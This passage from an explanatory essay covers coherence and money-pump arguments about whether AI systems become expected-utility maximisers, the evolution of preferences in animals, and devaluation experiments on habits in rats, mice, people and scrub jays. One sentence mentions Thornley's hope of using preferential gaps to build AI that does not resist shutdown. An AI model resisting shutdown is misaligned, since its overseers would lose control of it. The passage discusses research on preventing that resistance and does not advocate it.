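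Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied that nobody has explained what it means for a real agent to maximize expected utility. Grace relies on preferences inside the agent, but she describes a preference as a tendency to favor certain outcomes across a range of circumstances, which describes behavior. Ngo compares utility to the health points that characters have in video games. One could prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they take too much damage, but someone who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would learn nothing about how livers work. Another participant answered that a points system could still greatly help doctors decide which patients to treat first. Ngo agreed that it might, and said that economists use utilities in a similar way, but he objects to using utilities to reason about how an AI works inside.

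Ngo is right that the theorems don't show what to look for inside a neural network. But the gym program would still be wasting a dollar a week, so his complaint weakens any attempt to measure the pressure Grace describes more than it weakens her argument.

Shah came closer to agreeing. He accepted that if a system already has some weak goals, losses give it a reason to pursue them more consistently. He objected to the earlier step, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. He doubted, for instance, that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, cared about anything. Grace agreed that the pressure probably doesn't exist for a system with no goals, and that its strength elsewhere is unknown. The earlier step therefore has to rest on other arguments, such as Soares's point that long tasks reward persistence.

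### Refusing a bad trade without having a full ranking

Shah and Grace both assumed that an agent has to maximize expected utility to avoid exploitation. Elliott Thornley (2023), writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that anyone has proved this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve losses, and neither does a later version by Leonard Savage, which derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book theorems show that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept bets that guarantee a net loss, but these theorems restrict only beliefs. The complete class theorem shows that a policy is undominated only if it maximizes expected utility under some set of probabilities, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

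Some readers objected that these are obviously theorems about coherence, whatever Thornley calls them. The more interesting dispute is about completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. If it is indifferent between two pots of $10, it will prefer whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But a person who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might still be unable to choose if someone added a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent it. The egg and the album would need equal utilities, and so would the egg plus a dollar and the album, yet the person prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg alone.

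A trader can try to exploit the gap. Suppose a collector has the egg and $100. The trader offers the album for the egg, and the collector, who prefers neither, accepts. The trader then offers the egg back for the album and $1. If the collector accepts again, she has the egg and $99, which is worse than what she started with.

She can protect herself by never taking anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down. She turned down the egg and $100, so she refuses the egg and $99 and keeps the album. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the egg and $99 to the album.

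Thornley proves that the rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only if the agent prefers B to C and the rule forbids B for being worse than A. But because preferences are transitive, C is then also worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have taken A.

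The transitivity condition matters because without it the rule can make an agent act against its preferences. An agent with the circular fruit preferences could also use the rule to stop the pump. After trading an apple for a quince, it would refuse a pear because it likes pears less than apples, even though it likes pears better than the quince it now has.

Gustafsson rejects Thornley's rule because he holds that what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach, so the collector shouldn't take account of an egg she has already given up. This is at least arguable as a claim about rationality, but it is much weaker as a prediction about AI, since a system with a memory could easily take its earlier choices into account and would save money by doing so. The dispute also matters for the other three axioms, because Gustafsson's money pumps for them assume that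 preferences are complete.

### Two people sharing a pizza

John Wentworth and David Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), offer a different reason to expect gaps to close. They imagine that they have to share a pizza and that either of them can veto a change of topping. Their utilities are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
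| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of the other two. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. So they can end up keeping mushroom when those two trades would have got them pepperoni, which they both prefer.

They could agree in advance to drop these two vetoes. If both swaps then took place, David would gain 2 and lose 1, while John would lose 1 and gain 2, leaving each 1 better off. The pair would also have a complete ranking: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

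This might be a bad deal for David if chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up three times as often as chances to swap mushroom for anchovy. For every 2 points he gained, he would lose 3. Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomize when the contract is signed. If David drops his veto with probability one third, the two swaps happen equally often on average. The expected amount of anchovy stays the same, and pepperoni replaces some of the mushroom. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with gaps like these has an incentive to fill them, and that this incentive lasts until a utility function fits its preferences.

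Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell's pair considers only one swap at a time. If the pair could see both offers coming, they could accept the anchovy because it leads to pepperoni, and they wouldn't need a contract. If they couldn't see ahead, they would never find out what they had missed, so they would have no reason to change. The argument works best when someone with more foresight chooses the preferences of a shortsighted agent. Wentworth and Lorell anticipate this and suggest that a designer, evolution or gradient descent could set those preferences.

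Even then, filling a gap helps only if some offers are more likely than others. Suppose an agent has to choose between A and B. In half of cases, choosing B would lead to an improved version of A, and in the other half, choosing A would lead to an improved version of B. If the agent can't tell the cases apart and chooses A with probability $p$, its chance of missing an improvement on what it chose is

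$$0.5p + 0.5(1-p) = 0.5$$

Making it always choose A, or always choose B, changes nothing.

Wentworth and Lorell have found a real incentive to fill preferential gaps, but it depends on the agent's foresight and on the offers it is likely to meet. This matters in practice because Thornley hopes to use these gaps to build AI that doesn't resist being shut down. If training tends to fill them, his plan will be hard to carry out, even though no theorem rules it out.

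### Turning the theorems into a prediction

*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) examines the argument from exploitation to expected utility. According to Riley Harris's summary, the argument would let us predict how AI will behave if three claims were true: AI will avoid exploitation, avoiding exploitation means maximizing expected utility, and we can predict what expected utility maximizers will do. The philosopher Adam Bales rejects all three. An AI might remain exploitable because nobody exploits it, or because the losses are too small to be worth fixing. The collector with the album avoids exploitation without maximizing expected utility. And knowing that the twitching robot maximizes something doesn't help us predict its next move.

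Predicting what a particular system will do therefore has to start with what it cares about. Money pumps threaten only a system that cares about outcomes, such as how much money it ends up with. One participant in the debate over Shah's argument imagines high-school students trading in a pretend stock market. They don't care how much pretend money they finish with, but they love making the prices show their favorite funny numbers. Their market would be full of easy profits that nobody took.

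Another participant replied that the pranksters would soon run out of money, leaving the market to students who traded sensibly. Selection can produce coherence in this way without changing anyone's mind, but only if some students want to make money and losing it stops the others from trading. Inconsistent preferences can survive indefinitely if no trader exploits them or if the losses are too small to matter.

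Something also has to correct the inconsistency that causes the losses. AI Impacts lists roughly four requirements for an agent to do this by itself: it has to detect the inconsistency, face losses large enough to make the problem a priority, treat them as a reason to become consistent, and be able to change its own preferences. An agent might not meet the third requirement. If it paid thirty cents to get its own apple back, it might conclude that paying thirty cents for nothing is fine, since it approved of every step.

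Machine-learning training could instead correct inconsistencies without the model noticing them. If a model loses points by trading in circles during training, gradient descent can adjust the parameters responsible. We need experiments to find out how consistent this makes AI models, or how consistent natural selection has made animals. But training can correct only the losses that affect its score. A model that often has to trade speed against cost when it writes software may learn to do so very consistently, yet learn a quite different rate of exchange when it books travel. Unless some training task makes it trade speed in one job against cost in the other, nothing in its score will bring the two rates together.

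## When does natural selection favor preferences over fixed responses?

Coherence theorems assume an agent that already has preferences, so they can't explain why animals have any. The economist Arthur Robson argues that selection favors preferences when the same things stay good for a species over many generations but the best way to get them keeps changing. If the best way also stayed the same, a fixed response would be enough. Robson's critics think drives or simple heuristics can often produce the behavior he attributes to preferences.

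In most of this debate, a preference is a state inside the animal that represents one outcome or action as better than another and helps determine what the animal does. The coherence theorems do not require such a state.

### Why animals want food and not only offspring

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, treats evolution as a principal and the individual as its agent, a comparison he takes from the game theorist Ken Binmore. In economics, the principal might be a firm's owner and the agent a manager who knows much more about the firm's daily business. The owner can't dictate every decision, so she designs a contract that gives the manager a reason to raise profits. Evolution doesn't design anything, so the comparison is shorthand for selection among inherited motives.

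Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, apply this to an animal that has to choose which foods to look for and where. It produces offspring at the rate

$$\lambda(\pi_1 p_1,\ \pi_2 p_2,\ \dots)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of its time that it spends looking for food $i$, $p_i$ is its chance of finding that food at the place it has chosen, and $\lambda$ is a function that rises with the amount of each food. If the chances stayed the same for long enough, selection could fix both the places and the time shares. If they change too quickly for that, but the animal can observe them, it does best by inheriting $\lambda$ as its utility function and working out the rest for itself.

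Suppose an animal needs equal amounts of nuts and fish, and any surplus of either is useless. This year, an hour's search finds nuts 80% of the time and fish 40% of the time, so the animal should spend a third of its time on nuts and two thirds on fish. Next year the odds are reversed, so it should reverse the split. If it inherited this year's split as a fixed response, it would get only half the balanced meals it could get next year. It would do well in both years if it instead inherited a preference for balanced meals and could see how easy each food was to find.

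It may seem simpler for animals to want only offspring and to treat food as a means to them. Robson's answer is that no animal has enough offspring to learn from. In a stable population, each couple leaves two on average. Robson and Robalino imagine an option A that produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3. Option B has the opposite odds and averages 4/3. An animal with no inherited preference tries each option once, then commits to whichever produced more offspring, choosing at random if they tie. A does better with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the options tie with probability 4/9, so the animal commits to A with probability

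$$\frac{4}{9} + \frac{1}{2}\times\frac{4}{9} = \frac{2}{3}$$

Its average after committing is therefore

$$\frac{2}{3}\times\frac{5}{3} + \frac{1}{3}\times\frac{4}{3} = \frac{14}{9}$$

An animal that inherits a preference for A averages 15/9. This small difference compounds. If the two types start out equally common, the one with the inherited preference will outnumber the other about two to one after ten generations. More experimenting wouldn't help much. An animal that tried each option three times would still commit to A only 79% of the time, and by then it would already have had nine offspring on average.

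This example alone doesn't show that selection favors preferences over fixed responses, because an animal that chose A by reflex would do just as well. It shows only that the experience of many ancestors is a better guide than one animal's experience of its own offspring. The argument for preferences also depends on the foraging model, in which food is always good but the best way to find it changes.

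Robson also compares utility to the scores a chess program uses. Deep Blue couldn't search to the end of a game, so it had to score the positions it could reach, using the pieces left on each side and other features of the board. Such scores can come from analyzing many complete games. Similarly, an animal can't work out how a meal will affect the number of its grandchildren, and its liking for food serves roughly the same purpose as the score for a captured rook.

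Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe two extreme cases in which an animal wouldn't need this kind of preference. If it were born with all the information that selection had accumulated, it could simply want offspring. And if selection could assign the right value to every action in every local circumstance, the animal could be an automaton. People fit neither case. They aren't born knowing that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, but mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good to them. Rayo and Robson suggest that people aren't automata because the list of required responses would be immense, though they call this argument speculative.

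In Rayo and Robson's model, the best utility function for an animal with limited information can value food for its own sake as well as offspring, so the animal would give up some expected offspring for more food. This preference made up for what hunter-gatherers didn't know and led them to the best choices available, but it can stop doing so when conditions change. Rayo and Robson point out that people had fewer children as incomes rose in modern times.

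### Specialized mechanisms and simple rules

The animal that needs nuts and fish could do just as well without representing the value of anything, by looking for whichever food it has eaten less of lately. When fish take twice as long to find as nuts, this rule leads it to spend two thirds of its time looking for fish. If nuts become the scarcer food, it spends more of its time looking for nuts.

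Robson compares animals that choose flexibly by utility with animals whose genes dictate each choice. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen argues that Robson overlooks other possibilities. Vromen describes a third kind of animal, with many specialized mechanisms that each switch on under particular conditions and follow simple rules. Such an animal can behave flexibly because different circumstances activate different mechanisms.

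Vromen draws on two research programs. The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that two problems with different best solutions call for two specialized mechanisms, since one general mechanism would handle both less efficiently. They infer that such mechanisms exist from experiments on reasoning. People often misapply the rule that if P implies Q, and Q is false, then P is false, but they do much better when the same problem is about catching someone who cheats on a social agreement. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study "fast and frugal" heuristics, which use few cues and little computation but work well in the environments they suit.

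These mechanisms work best on problems that recur. Vromen accepts that the benefits of a general ability to weigh options might outweigh its drawbacks if enough problems were new, so his dispute with Robson is partly about which problems our ancestors faced. He objects that Robson gives no evidence that our ancestors faced the problems in Robson's models, or that they ever competed with simple automata.

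Vromen also sees a tension in Robson's appeal to novelty. Before selection can attach a value to a new food, the food has to be around for many generations, and by then it isn't new. Robson could reply that selection attaches values to long-standing properties such as sweetness, which a new food may share. That seems right, but it limits the theory, because inherited preferences then help an animal only to find new ways of getting what its ancestors already valued.

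Robson also argues that preferences take less memory than fixed responses, which resembles the argument about the map and the table of moves. An animal choosing among 100 foods would need 4,950 rules to store the right choice for every pair, but only 100 values if it gave each food a value and could compare them. Vromen replies that fixed responses don't have to work pair by pair, and that comparing values takes effort every time. An animal that always took the sweetest food in reach would need only that one rule.

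In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, Robson (2001) argues that evolutionary success requires a particular utility function. In his model, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options that supply food at unknown rates. It tries them in turn, tracks the difference in their total utility, and settles on the one that is ahead once the difference is large enough. If the animal's utility function reflects the rate at which food produces offspring, this rule is evolutionarily optimal whatever the payoffs are. Conversely, any rule that is optimal for every possible set of payoffs must choose as if it used that utility function.

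Vromen objects that behavior fixed entirely by genes could also fit the utility function. He is right, because the "as if" result, like the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, describes choices and not what produces them.

Robson is less convincing when he doubts that our ancestors could have kept the running total. He himself cites a 1978 experiment in which great tits chose between two options with unknown chances of success. The birds gave up some immediate food to learn more about the options, and came within 5% of the best possible payoff. Great tits can evidently get close to the optimal strategy, although this doesn't show that the first animals with preferences could.

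### Sterelny's case for drives

The philosopher Kim Sterelny also doubts that most animals need preferences, but his reason is that they have reliable information about their own needs. His argument belongs to a tradition based on the environmental complexity thesis, which the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in the 1990s. According to this thesis, the function of cognition is to help an organism deal with environmental complexity, meaning variation that matters to the organism. Cognition also has drawbacks, so selection should favor it only where the benefits of better behavior outweigh them.

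In *The Natural History of Desire*, Spurrett (2015) sets out the argument of Sterelny's 2003 book, *Thought in a Hostile World*. Sterelny begins with animals that respond to a single cue. A cockroach, for example, runs when hairs on its head detect a gust of air. This response takes few resources, and it works as long as enough gusts come from something about to strike. Sterelny calls an environment transparent when simple cues reliably indicate what matters to the animal.

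Other organisms can exploit an animal that relies on one cue. Some predators imitate the flashes that fireflies use to find mates, and eat the fireflies that respond. Reed warblers face a similar problem with cuckoos, which lay eggs that look much like theirs. A warbler deciding whether to reject an egg uses the egg's size, color and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has been near the nest.

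An animal may also need several responses to the same thing. A vervet monkey that sees an eagle may hide, get ready to fight or just become more alert. Sterelny thinks belief-like states evolve when animals combine many cues and can use the result to guide several kinds of behavior.

Sterelny doesn't think the same argument works for motivation. The parts of one body gain nothing by deceiving each other, so selection should make the signals for hunger, thirst and cold clear and reliable. He asks what an animal would gain from a preference about drinks if thirst already makes it drink when it needs water.

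When two drives conflict, a built-in order of priority can determine which one an animal acts on. Sea slugs, for example, eat almost anything and would eat their own eggs if a hormone they release while laying didn't suppress feeding. Because of this hormone, a slug doesn't have to represent its eggs as more valuable than food.

Sterelny uses "preference" more strictly than most of the other participants, to mean a representation of a goal in the outside world that an animal can use to work out what to do. He thinks such preferences evolved in hominids and perhaps a few other species, because they help when an animal has many possible actions or needs that its ancestors never had. He expects them to control only part of behavior, even in people.

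Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that the line between drives and preferences is so sharp. Many birds and mammals can learn to want new things, an ability Sterelny attributes to animals with preferences. An animal that regularly passes a landmark on its way to food comes to value reaching the landmark, and for a while the landmark can reward other behavior even when no food follows. Papineau concludes that people want a wider range of things than other animals because they can represent more things, not because their motivation works differently.

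### Trading one need against another

Spurrett accepts Sterelny's account of belief but thinks he makes motivation too easy. Signals inside the body can be ambiguous without any deception. Artificial sweeteners set off the receptors for sugar, and the response of salt receptors depends on how much sodium is already in the body. A human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, while lips have almost no cold receptors, so the brain has to combine many signals to determine whether the body is too cold. (Genes in the same body can also have conflicting interests.)

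Spurrett's more important argument is that even with perfect signals of how cold or thirsty it is, an animal still wouldn't know which response to choose. A cold animal can shiver, huddle with others or move somewhere warmer. A thirsty one can drink, or eat food that contains water. Each option involves some mixture of energy, time and danger, and being eaten once is much worse than often being slightly hungry.

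Suppose an animal needs both nuts and fish, and a predator appears near where it fishes. If safety always has priority over food, the animal will stay away however hungry it is and however small the danger. If food always has priority, it will fish beside the predator even when it is nearly full. Always looking for whichever food it has eaten less of doesn't help, because that rule ignores danger. The animal needs to accept more risk when it needs fish more, and a fixed order of priority doesn't allow that.

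Spurrett (2018), in *The Descent of Preferences*, argues that animals can solve this problem by representing the value of each available action in their current situation. These values can't be measured in calories, because an animal is sometimes short of water or time instead, so they must be in a more abstract unit, which Spurrett identifies with utility. He claims that such values can make choices more efficient, but not that efficient choice requires them.

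Representing values also takes resources, but it may not take many. Spurrett cites experiments in which monkeys earned juice by looking at one of two targets. Before the monkeys moved their eyes, neural activity in the circuits that control eye movements, which the monkeys needed anyway, varied with how much juice each target was likely to bring. The experiments also partly answer Vromen's objection, since signs of value appeared inside the animal as well as in its choices, at least for one simple kind of choice.

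Taken by itself, Spurrett's argument suggests that organisms should represent the values of their options comprehensively and consistently. He admits that none of them do, and gives three reasons:

- *Relative coding.* Nervous systems tend to encode amounts relative to a changing baseline. Adding a poor third option can therefore shrink the represented difference between two good ones.
- *Grouping.* It is quicker to choose between foraging and resting first, and between kinds of foraging later. An animal may also flee whenever danger passes some threshold, without comparing flight with anything else it could do.
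- *Scattered processing.* Different parts of the brain may evaluate the same thing separately and disagree. Someone who has given up a drug may still turn to look at things associated with it.

An omnivore might rank foods in fine detail and still use a crude rule to switch between feeding and fleeing. Selection for efficiency gives some reason to expect consistent choices among foods, but much less reason to expect a single set of values to govern everything the animal does.

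Preferences in Spurrett's sense don't require planning either. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, Spurrett points to model-free reinforcement learning, in which a system learns how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. When the reward differs from what it expected, it adjusts its estimate, and over time it chooses better actions. It never learns where its actions lead, so it has no world model. Spurrett concludes that preferences could have evolved before beliefs. He warns that these systems often have an easier task than animals do. For example, a program learning chess usually receives the exact position of every piece and doesn't have to recognize a bishop by sight.

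Selection could therefore produce an animal with preferences but no ability to plan. Robson's forager may need to know where nuts are plentiful this year, but it can learn this by coming to value going to one place more than another. Neither the foraging model nor Spurrett's argument shows whether it also predicts what it will find there.

### Where the theories disagree

The four theories make different predictions about which environments should produce preferences:

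| Theory | Preferences should evolve where | Something simpler should evolve where |
|---|---|---|
| Robson | The same things stay good for generations, but only the individual can find out how best to get them | The whole problem stays the same long enough for selection to fix the best response |
| Sterelny | Animals have many possible actions and needs that are new to their species | Internal signals are reliable and a fixed order of priority among drives works well enough |
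| Spurrett | Actions compete for the same body parts and have varied costs and returns, and better choices repay the cost of representing values | One cue reliably indicates the right action, or a response uses a body part that does nothing else |
| Vromen | Many problems are new, so that general reasoning repays its costs | The same problems recur, and a specialized mechanism can handle each one |

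(Robson's prediction that selection favors maximizing expected utility also assumes that risks strike individuals independently, since a risk that a whole population shares can favor different choices.)

All four would expect a fixed response where a single cue is as reliable as the gust of air is for the cockroach. They disagree about an animal that has accurate information about its needs and faces familiar kinds of problems, but whose options vary in effort or risk from day to day. Sterelny would expect drives in a fixed order, and the evolutionary psychologists Vromen draws on would expect a collection of specialized mechanisms. Spurrett would expect represented values wherever the gain in efficiency was large enough, and Robson's model supports the same expectation if the best choice changes too fast for selection to make it a fixed response.

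Spurrett notes that very hungry animals often take foraging risks that better-fed animals avoid. This counts against the idea that safety always comes first, but it doesn't show that the animals compare safety and food on a single scale. They might have a threshold for fleeing that rises with hunger, and Spurrett accepts that animals might make only a patchwork of separate comparisons.

A third need would make a better test. Suppose that, for an animal in a given state, a gram of food just makes up for a certain risk, and two milliliters of water are worth the same as that gram. If the animal uses one scale, the water should also just make up for the risk. With a separate rule for each pair of needs, the amounts will agree only by luck or because selection has tuned the rules to match.

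## Which animals act on the expected results of their actions?

Rats, mice and people act on the expected results of their actions, since they can stop working for a reward once they no longer want it. Scrub jays and ravens also seem to prepare for needs they don't have yet, though simpler kinds of learning may explain some of this behavior. Bumblebees handle new problems flexibly, but it is less clear that they act on a result they expect.

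An animal that learns in the model-free way Spurrett describes needs only a stored value for each action. *Investigating habits* (Smith and Graybiel, 2014) describes recent work that treats habits as the product of model-free learning. In model-based control, the animal predicts the result of an action and considers how much it wants that result now. Experimenters tell the two kinds of control apart by changing the value of the food that the action earns.

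### How outcome devaluation works

In the usual experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. Next, the experimenter makes the pellets unattractive while the rat is away from the lever. The experimenter either lets the rat eat some pellets and then injects it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, or lets it eat its fill of pellets just before the test. Finally, the rat goes back to the lever, and the experimenter counts its presses without delivering any pellets.

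The experimenter withholds the pellets because a model-free rat would otherwise soon pass the test too. Suppose the rat stores a value $Q$ for pressing, and each press moves $Q$ a tenth of the way towards the reward $r$ that follows:

$$Q \leftarrow Q + 0.1\,(r - Q)$$

If a pellet is worth 1, long training brings $Q$ close to 1. After the nausea, a pellet is worth −1. (*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, a 2011 modeling paper, uses the same two values.) $Q$ is still about 1, because the rat learned to dislike the pellets away from the lever. If pressing now produced pellets, $Q$ would drop to 0.8 after one press, 0.62 after two, and below zero after seven. The rat would stop pressing without ever having predicted a pellet.

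When pressing the lever produces nothing, $Q$ drifts towards zero equally fast whether or not the rat still likes pellets. So if rats with an aversion to the pellets press less than rats without one, the best explanation is that the averse rats have combined two things they learned separately: the lever produces pellets, and pellets are now nasty.

This is a very modest form of planning, in which the rat compares the expected results of pressing and not pressing, looking one step ahead. Success at this doesn't show that the rat's choices are consistent with one another, or whether it would act on hunger or fear if it felt both.

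### How actions become habits

Dickinson and his colleague Christopher Adams were the first to report that rats pass this test, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (Adams and Dickinson, 1981). They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food regardless of what they did. They then gave one group an aversion to the food it had earned and a control group an aversion to the free food. In one experiment the two foods came on separate days, and in another they alternated within each session. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the food they had earned pressed less than the control group.

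A general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, because the control group had been ill and developed an aversion to a food too. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two groups' aversions were about equally strong.

Adams found in 1982 that the amount of training affects whether rats press a lever less when their food is devalued. Rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed less, but rats that had earned 500 pressed out of habit, as much as rats whose food was still good.

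Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026) found the same change in mice (*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*). They held the animals' heads still so that later studies could record from the same brain cells for days. The mice pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. After initial training, all 27 moved to a schedule on which a press earned a drink about once every 30 seconds, in daily one-hour sessions. One group stayed on it for two days and the other for seven.

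Each mouse then took two ten-minute tests without rewards. Before one test it could drink as much as it liked of the flavor it had worked for, and before the second it had the same free access to the other flavor. The mice with two days of training pressed much less after filling up on the flavor they had earned. The mice with seven days showed no significant difference between the two tests.

Manusky and colleagues also reversed the effect of pressing. For an hour, a drink arrived automatically every 20 seconds, but any press restarted the clock, so mice got the most drinks by not pressing. The briefly trained mice pressed less, while the overtrained mice pressed more than the briefly trained ones and so got fewer drinks.

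The overtrained mice still had the ability to act on expected results. In a further experiment with 39 mice, including some of the 27, Manusky and colleagues silenced the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain that earlier studies had linked to habits. They silenced it only around the tests, after training. Overtrained mice with the region silenced cut back on the devalued flavor again, so they must still have known which flavor the lever produced.

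Bouton (2021) reviews his laboratory's research on rats in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*. After a rat's behavior has become habitual, moving the rat to a different place or giving it unexpected rewards can make the behavior goal-directed again. Bouton concludes that habit learning suppresses what the animal knows about the results of its actions but does not erase it.

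Bouton found that a lot of practice doesn't always create a habit. His group trained rats to press a lever for food only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and more than 1,000 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less when the researchers devalued the food. In experiments without a tone, about 360 rewarded presses could be enough to form a habit.

The difference seems to depend on how predictable the reward is. A random half of the tones had ended without any food. When the researchers let rats earn food during every tone, the rats formed a habit, while rats with the same number of rewards spread over twice as many tones did not. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the result is certain. But this can't fully explain the results, because when the signal was a lever sliding into the cage, rats formed habits even if half the signals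 ended without food.

Habits also form more easily when a reward becomes available after a certain time than when it depends on the number of presses, perhaps because pressing faster then brings little extra food. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, a 2022 study, used rewards that depended on the number of presses. Even with at least 100 training sessions, the rats as a group still pressed less after drinking their fill of alcohol, though some individuals became more habitual. In 2010, Kosaki and Dickinson found that extensively trained rats also stayed goal-directed if they had been choosing between two actions that earned different foods.

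Within a single lifetime, rats tend to keep acting on expected results when rewards are uncertain or they have a choice to make, and to stop when one response reliably works. This resembles the prediction of Robson's model that, over generations, selection can produce a fixed response to a stable problem.

### Why failing the test proves less than passing it

It is surprisingly hard to train habits in people in a laboratory. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In the first experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid unpleasant shocks to the left or right wrist. Some practiced twice with each signal, others 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Pressing to protect that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist,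 and the extra practice had no significant effect on the difference.

A second experiment used loud noises and up to 96 practice trials per signal. Once a noise could no longer occur, presses to prevent it fell by 79%, and the people with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least. A third had people practice responses either 32 or 160 times and made them respond quickly so that habits were more likely to show. The last two attempts repeated a 2009 experiment by Tricomi and colleagues, who had trained people to press keys for snacks and found more habitual pressing after three days of training than after one. That experiment was the only published demonstration that overtraining produces habits in people, and neither attempt reproduced its result.

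Two other teams also failed to reproduce the result, but noticed that most of their participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day of training. They suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that further training can't add much. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Someone who has just eaten a lot of a snack may be happy to earn more for later.

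To make the loss of value harder to miss, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth money. After one or three days of training, they told participants that one of the two would now cost them money. Of 107 people, 71 clearly changed their pressing. The other 36 changed it less, but most still shifted in the right direction. Behavior was less habit-like after three days of training than after one, with 40 of 52 people clearly changing their pressing after three days and 31 of 55 after one.

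People who still rated the devalued picture as fairly pleasant also adjusted their pressing less. The correlation between how well the devaluation worked and how much pressing changed was 0.32, and it was 0.20 and 0.28 in the two earlier teams' data. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation may not explain every apparent habit, but it does make some goal-directed people look habitual.

The animal experiments are less exposed to this problem. Manusky and colleagues checked in eight separate mice that filling up on one flavor made them prefer the other, and the briefly trained mice responded to the same treatment. The overtrained mice also did badly when pressing delayed the drink, a test that doesn't depend on devaluation.

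Rats can fail to respond to devaluation for reasons other than habit. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, 2017) reports that rats responded to devaluation after eight days of training, but not after two days or 16. A habit would explain the failure at 16 days, but two days seems too short to form one. The rats trained for two days may not yet have learned which food the lever produced.

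A rat may also know what food to expect without knowing that it no longer likes that food. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one session in which the sequence earned sugar water, they made eight rats ill immediately and another eight ill six hours later, too late for the rats to connect the illness with the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats made ill immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

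In their other experiment, Balleine and colleagues made all the rats ill immediately, then let half of them taste the sugar water again before the test. Only those rats cut back on the first action. It seems that a rat has to discover its new dislike by tasting the food before that dislike can affect an action further from the reward. (The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats could respond to devaluation without another taste, but in his apparatus the actions he measured came immediately before the food.)

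Passing the test is good evidence that an animal acts on expected results, but failing it is poor evidence that the animal can't. A species may fail only because the experimenters trained it too little or too much, or didn't spoil the food, which makes species hard to compare.

### Turning the same way or going to the same place

Researchers have tested a wider range of animals in mazes. In the 1940s, the psychologist Edward Tolman used a plus-shaped maze to challenge Clark Hull's theory that learning consists of links between stimuli and responses. *Place vs. Response Learning* (Goodman, 2021) describes a later version in which a rat always starts in the north arm and finds food in the west arm. The rat can succeed by learning either to turn right or where the food is. If it then starts from the south arm, a right turn takes it east, so going west shows that it learned where the food is.

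When rats trained in a maze start from a new position, they often go to the correct place if they have had some training, but after a lot of training they tend to repeat the turn they learned. Psychologists have used similar tasks with turtles, salamanders, chickens, horses and sharks.

An animal that goes to the right place from a new starting point has learned more than a movement, but it may not be planning. It could be following a rule such as "head for the window", just as the robot on the open grid needed only the rule "move closer to the goal". Going to the right place also doesn't show that the animal would stay away if it no longer wanted the food. Tolman found better evidence in other mazes, where rats took shortcuts they had never used before.

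### Birds that prepare for later

Western scrub jays hide food and come back for it, so researchers can use them to study how animals prepare for the future. In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby, Alexis and colleagues (2007) had jays wake up in two rooms on alternate mornings. One room always provided breakfast and the other never did. During this period the jays got only powdered pine nuts, which they couldn't hide. Then one evening they got whole nuts and access to both rooms, and they hid about three times as many nuts in the room without breakfast.

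Model-free learning has trouble explaining this, because the jays had never hidden food in either room and so had no stored value for doing it. Another possible explanation is that they hid food wherever they remembered being hungry. But in another experiment, both rooms provided breakfast (peanuts in one, dog kibble in the other). The jays tended to hide each food in the room that usually lacked it.

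Correia, Dickinson and Clayton (2007), in *Western scrub-jays anticipate future needs independently of their current motivational state*, tested whether jays could hide food based on what they would want later rather than what they wanted at the time. They let jays eat their fill of one food before hiding food, and their fill of a different food before recovering it. At first, the jays hid the food they currently wanted. After experiencing a recovery, they hid more of the food they would want at the next one, even though they had just eaten their fill of it.

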